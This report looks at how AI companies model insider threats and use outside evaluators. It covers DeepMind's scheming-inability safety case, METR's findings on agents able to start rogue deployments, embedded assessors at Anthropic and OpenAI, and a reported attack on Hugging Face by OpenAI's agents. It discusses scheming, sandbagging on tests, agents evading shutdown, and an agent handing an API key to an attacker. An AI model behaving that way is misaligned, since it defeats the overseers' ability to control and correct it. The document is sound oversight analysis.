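Nuclear regulators already write insiders into their threat models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design basis threat for power plants includes an internal threat. It also assumes that outside attackers may have help from someone inside, who might only pass on information or might disable alarms and join the assault. Plants must keep checking people who have unescorted access and limit the damage that any of them could do. The Commission keeps the details secret to avoid helping attackers, so the public cannot judge whether it assumes insiders who are capable enough.

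Computer security has moved in the same direction. Companies used to put a firewall around their network and largely trust whatever was inside it, so an intruder who got through could move around freely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the alternative in *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020). A zero-trust system doesn't trust a computer just because it belongs to the company or is on its network. It checks each request for access to a file or service against a policy, and grants only as much access as the task needs.

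Zero trust removes the assumption that "internal" means "safe", but NIST points out that it has limits. The administrators who write the access policy could change it to let themselves or someone else in. A thief with an employee's credentials can do whatever that employee is allowed to do. NIST also warned that an attacker might trick an automated agent into doing something the attacker has no permission to do.

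### Google DeepMind's argument about ability

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that relied on the model's lack of ability, not on its loyalty. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, summarise it in two parts:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people. It would also need "situational awareness", which means understanding its own circumstances, such as whether anyone is watching it.
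2. Tests on simpler stand-in tasks suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The first part relies on the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so. Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling, case studies or data to support this. DeepMind's argument assumed that ordinary employees could not do much damage, although it did not assume that the AI model was loyal.

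Barrett and colleagues give two counter-examples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both incidents required only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks, not stealth.

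Both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was too small to count as severe under the reviewers' definition, which starts at $1 billion or 100 deaths. The Germanwings crash is a better counter-example. The co-pilot deliberately killed 150 people while under an airline's ordinary oversight, and he had to hide only his illness to do it.

The second part of the argument also assumes that the model was not sandbagging in the tests.

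The reviewers had trouble with step 1 too, because they couldn't tell who would use the model. DeepMind's argument covered "internal deployment", which might have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also noticed two kinds of threat that a list of separate risks can miss. A person might misuse a model that is itself scheming, or today's model might weaken safeguards in a way that only a later model exploits. Because of the second threat, a threat model should include retired systems that once had access.

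An inability argument also holds only for a limited time, because developers are working to give their models a better understanding of their situation, which makes the models more useful. Barrett and colleagues therefore want the author to state what observation would invalidate the case.

Six people, working about one day a week for three months with little help from DeepMind, found the weakest premise in its argument. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument clearly enough to criticise.

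### METR's Frontier Risk Report

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluators treated the companies' own AI agents as suspects. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored them. METR then asked three questions about the agents:

- Means: what harmful actions could they take?
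- Motive: might they attempt any?
- Opportunity: could an attempt succeed despite the safeguards?

METR considered the threat of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change considerably within months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July.

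This comes close to the six steps, because METR did not assume that safety training had removed the motive, and it assessed whole companies instead of single models. The evidence still came from the companies, and METR openly describes how that affected the report. Each company could leave the exercise at any point without METR saying so, so readers can't tell whether any company besides the four named took part and left. METR mentioned redactions only where it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment, and it acknowledges that it needs good working relationships with the companies.

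The companies could not veto the report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. METR stands by its conclusions and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Outsiders have often tested only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. It proposes that evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

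Anthropic started doing this with METR in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article on a Ukrainian technology site, reports that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

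METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, had looser terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this, and it listed broadly what it could and could not discuss.

The assessment's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A UK House of Commons committee asked for the full version. On 4 December White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused because the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

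Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from Parliament. This is a strong point because, although the public would still have to trust someone, a person Anthropic had not chosen would read the evidence.

### Who pays METR, and who might compromise it

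METR is funded by donations. It has not accepted money from AI companies and does not take donations from employees of the leading developers. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so no single company could bankrupt it. But it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models and could not do most of this work if they stopped cooperating.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. One reason is that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Another is that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR discloses, and that METR shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

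METR's published work is some evidence against the charge. METR rejected Anthropic's survey, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it concluded that Anthropic's models from mid-July had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. But in both reviews METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. That could mean Anthropic was right, or that METR was willing to criticise the details but reluctant to challenge the verdict. A second evaluator without the same friendships could help to settle which. The objection about authority is harder to answer, since only a law or a contract that Anthropic can't cancel would meet it.

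METR's staff also belong on the list in step 1, because they can now access much of what Anthropic is protecting. To limit what any one of them could leak, METR checks the backgrounds of new staff, lets only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model see its answers, and uses codenames like "playful-panda" for such models (METR, 2026).

Outsiders have already attacked METR. METR (2026) reports that in March a researcher was running AI agents on a personal server when a fault in the software silently turned off the login. An attacker found the server and got an API key by asking one of the agents for it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of access to public models. METR was slow to notice partly because a developer had given it the access for free, so there was no bill or spending limit.

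In May, hackers probed METR's systems, possibly looking for access to the most advanced models. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database that was not supposed to contain sensitive results but did. METR believes nobody took them. It had kept its most sensitive information separate, which limited what either incident could expose. An evaluator that works with several rival companies is an attractive target because a thief might find all their secrets in one place.

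### OpenAI's four assessors

In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, the company named four outside organisations. They have different jobs:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of trial-and-error training so far, including any that OpenAI's own tests missed.
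- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers to find and fix problems.

Sam Altman promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

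Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI turned down. But it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, even though unreleased models took part in the Hugging Face attack. Those results go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the public will have to rely on the committee to act on them.

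Apollo's terms create a different obstacle. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but if an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also makes Apollo depend on OpenAI for some evidence about the company, which step 5 tries to avoid. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the deal.

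Goodfire is the least like an auditor. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. An assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a motive to please it, although Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

### The auditors promised in the White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Companies normally pay the auditors they hire and can replace them, as they do with accountants, which gives the auditors a financial reason not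 to upset their clients. METR and Transluce avoid this conflict by refusing payment.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says she thinks outside checks are valuable but that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. An accountant can compare a company's accounts with settled standards, but AI companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to be proved wrong, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control.

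According to Reuters, the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The auditors could start on step 1 before the standards are due, because they can check who and what has access to a company's models without first agreeing on how to tell whether a model is safe.
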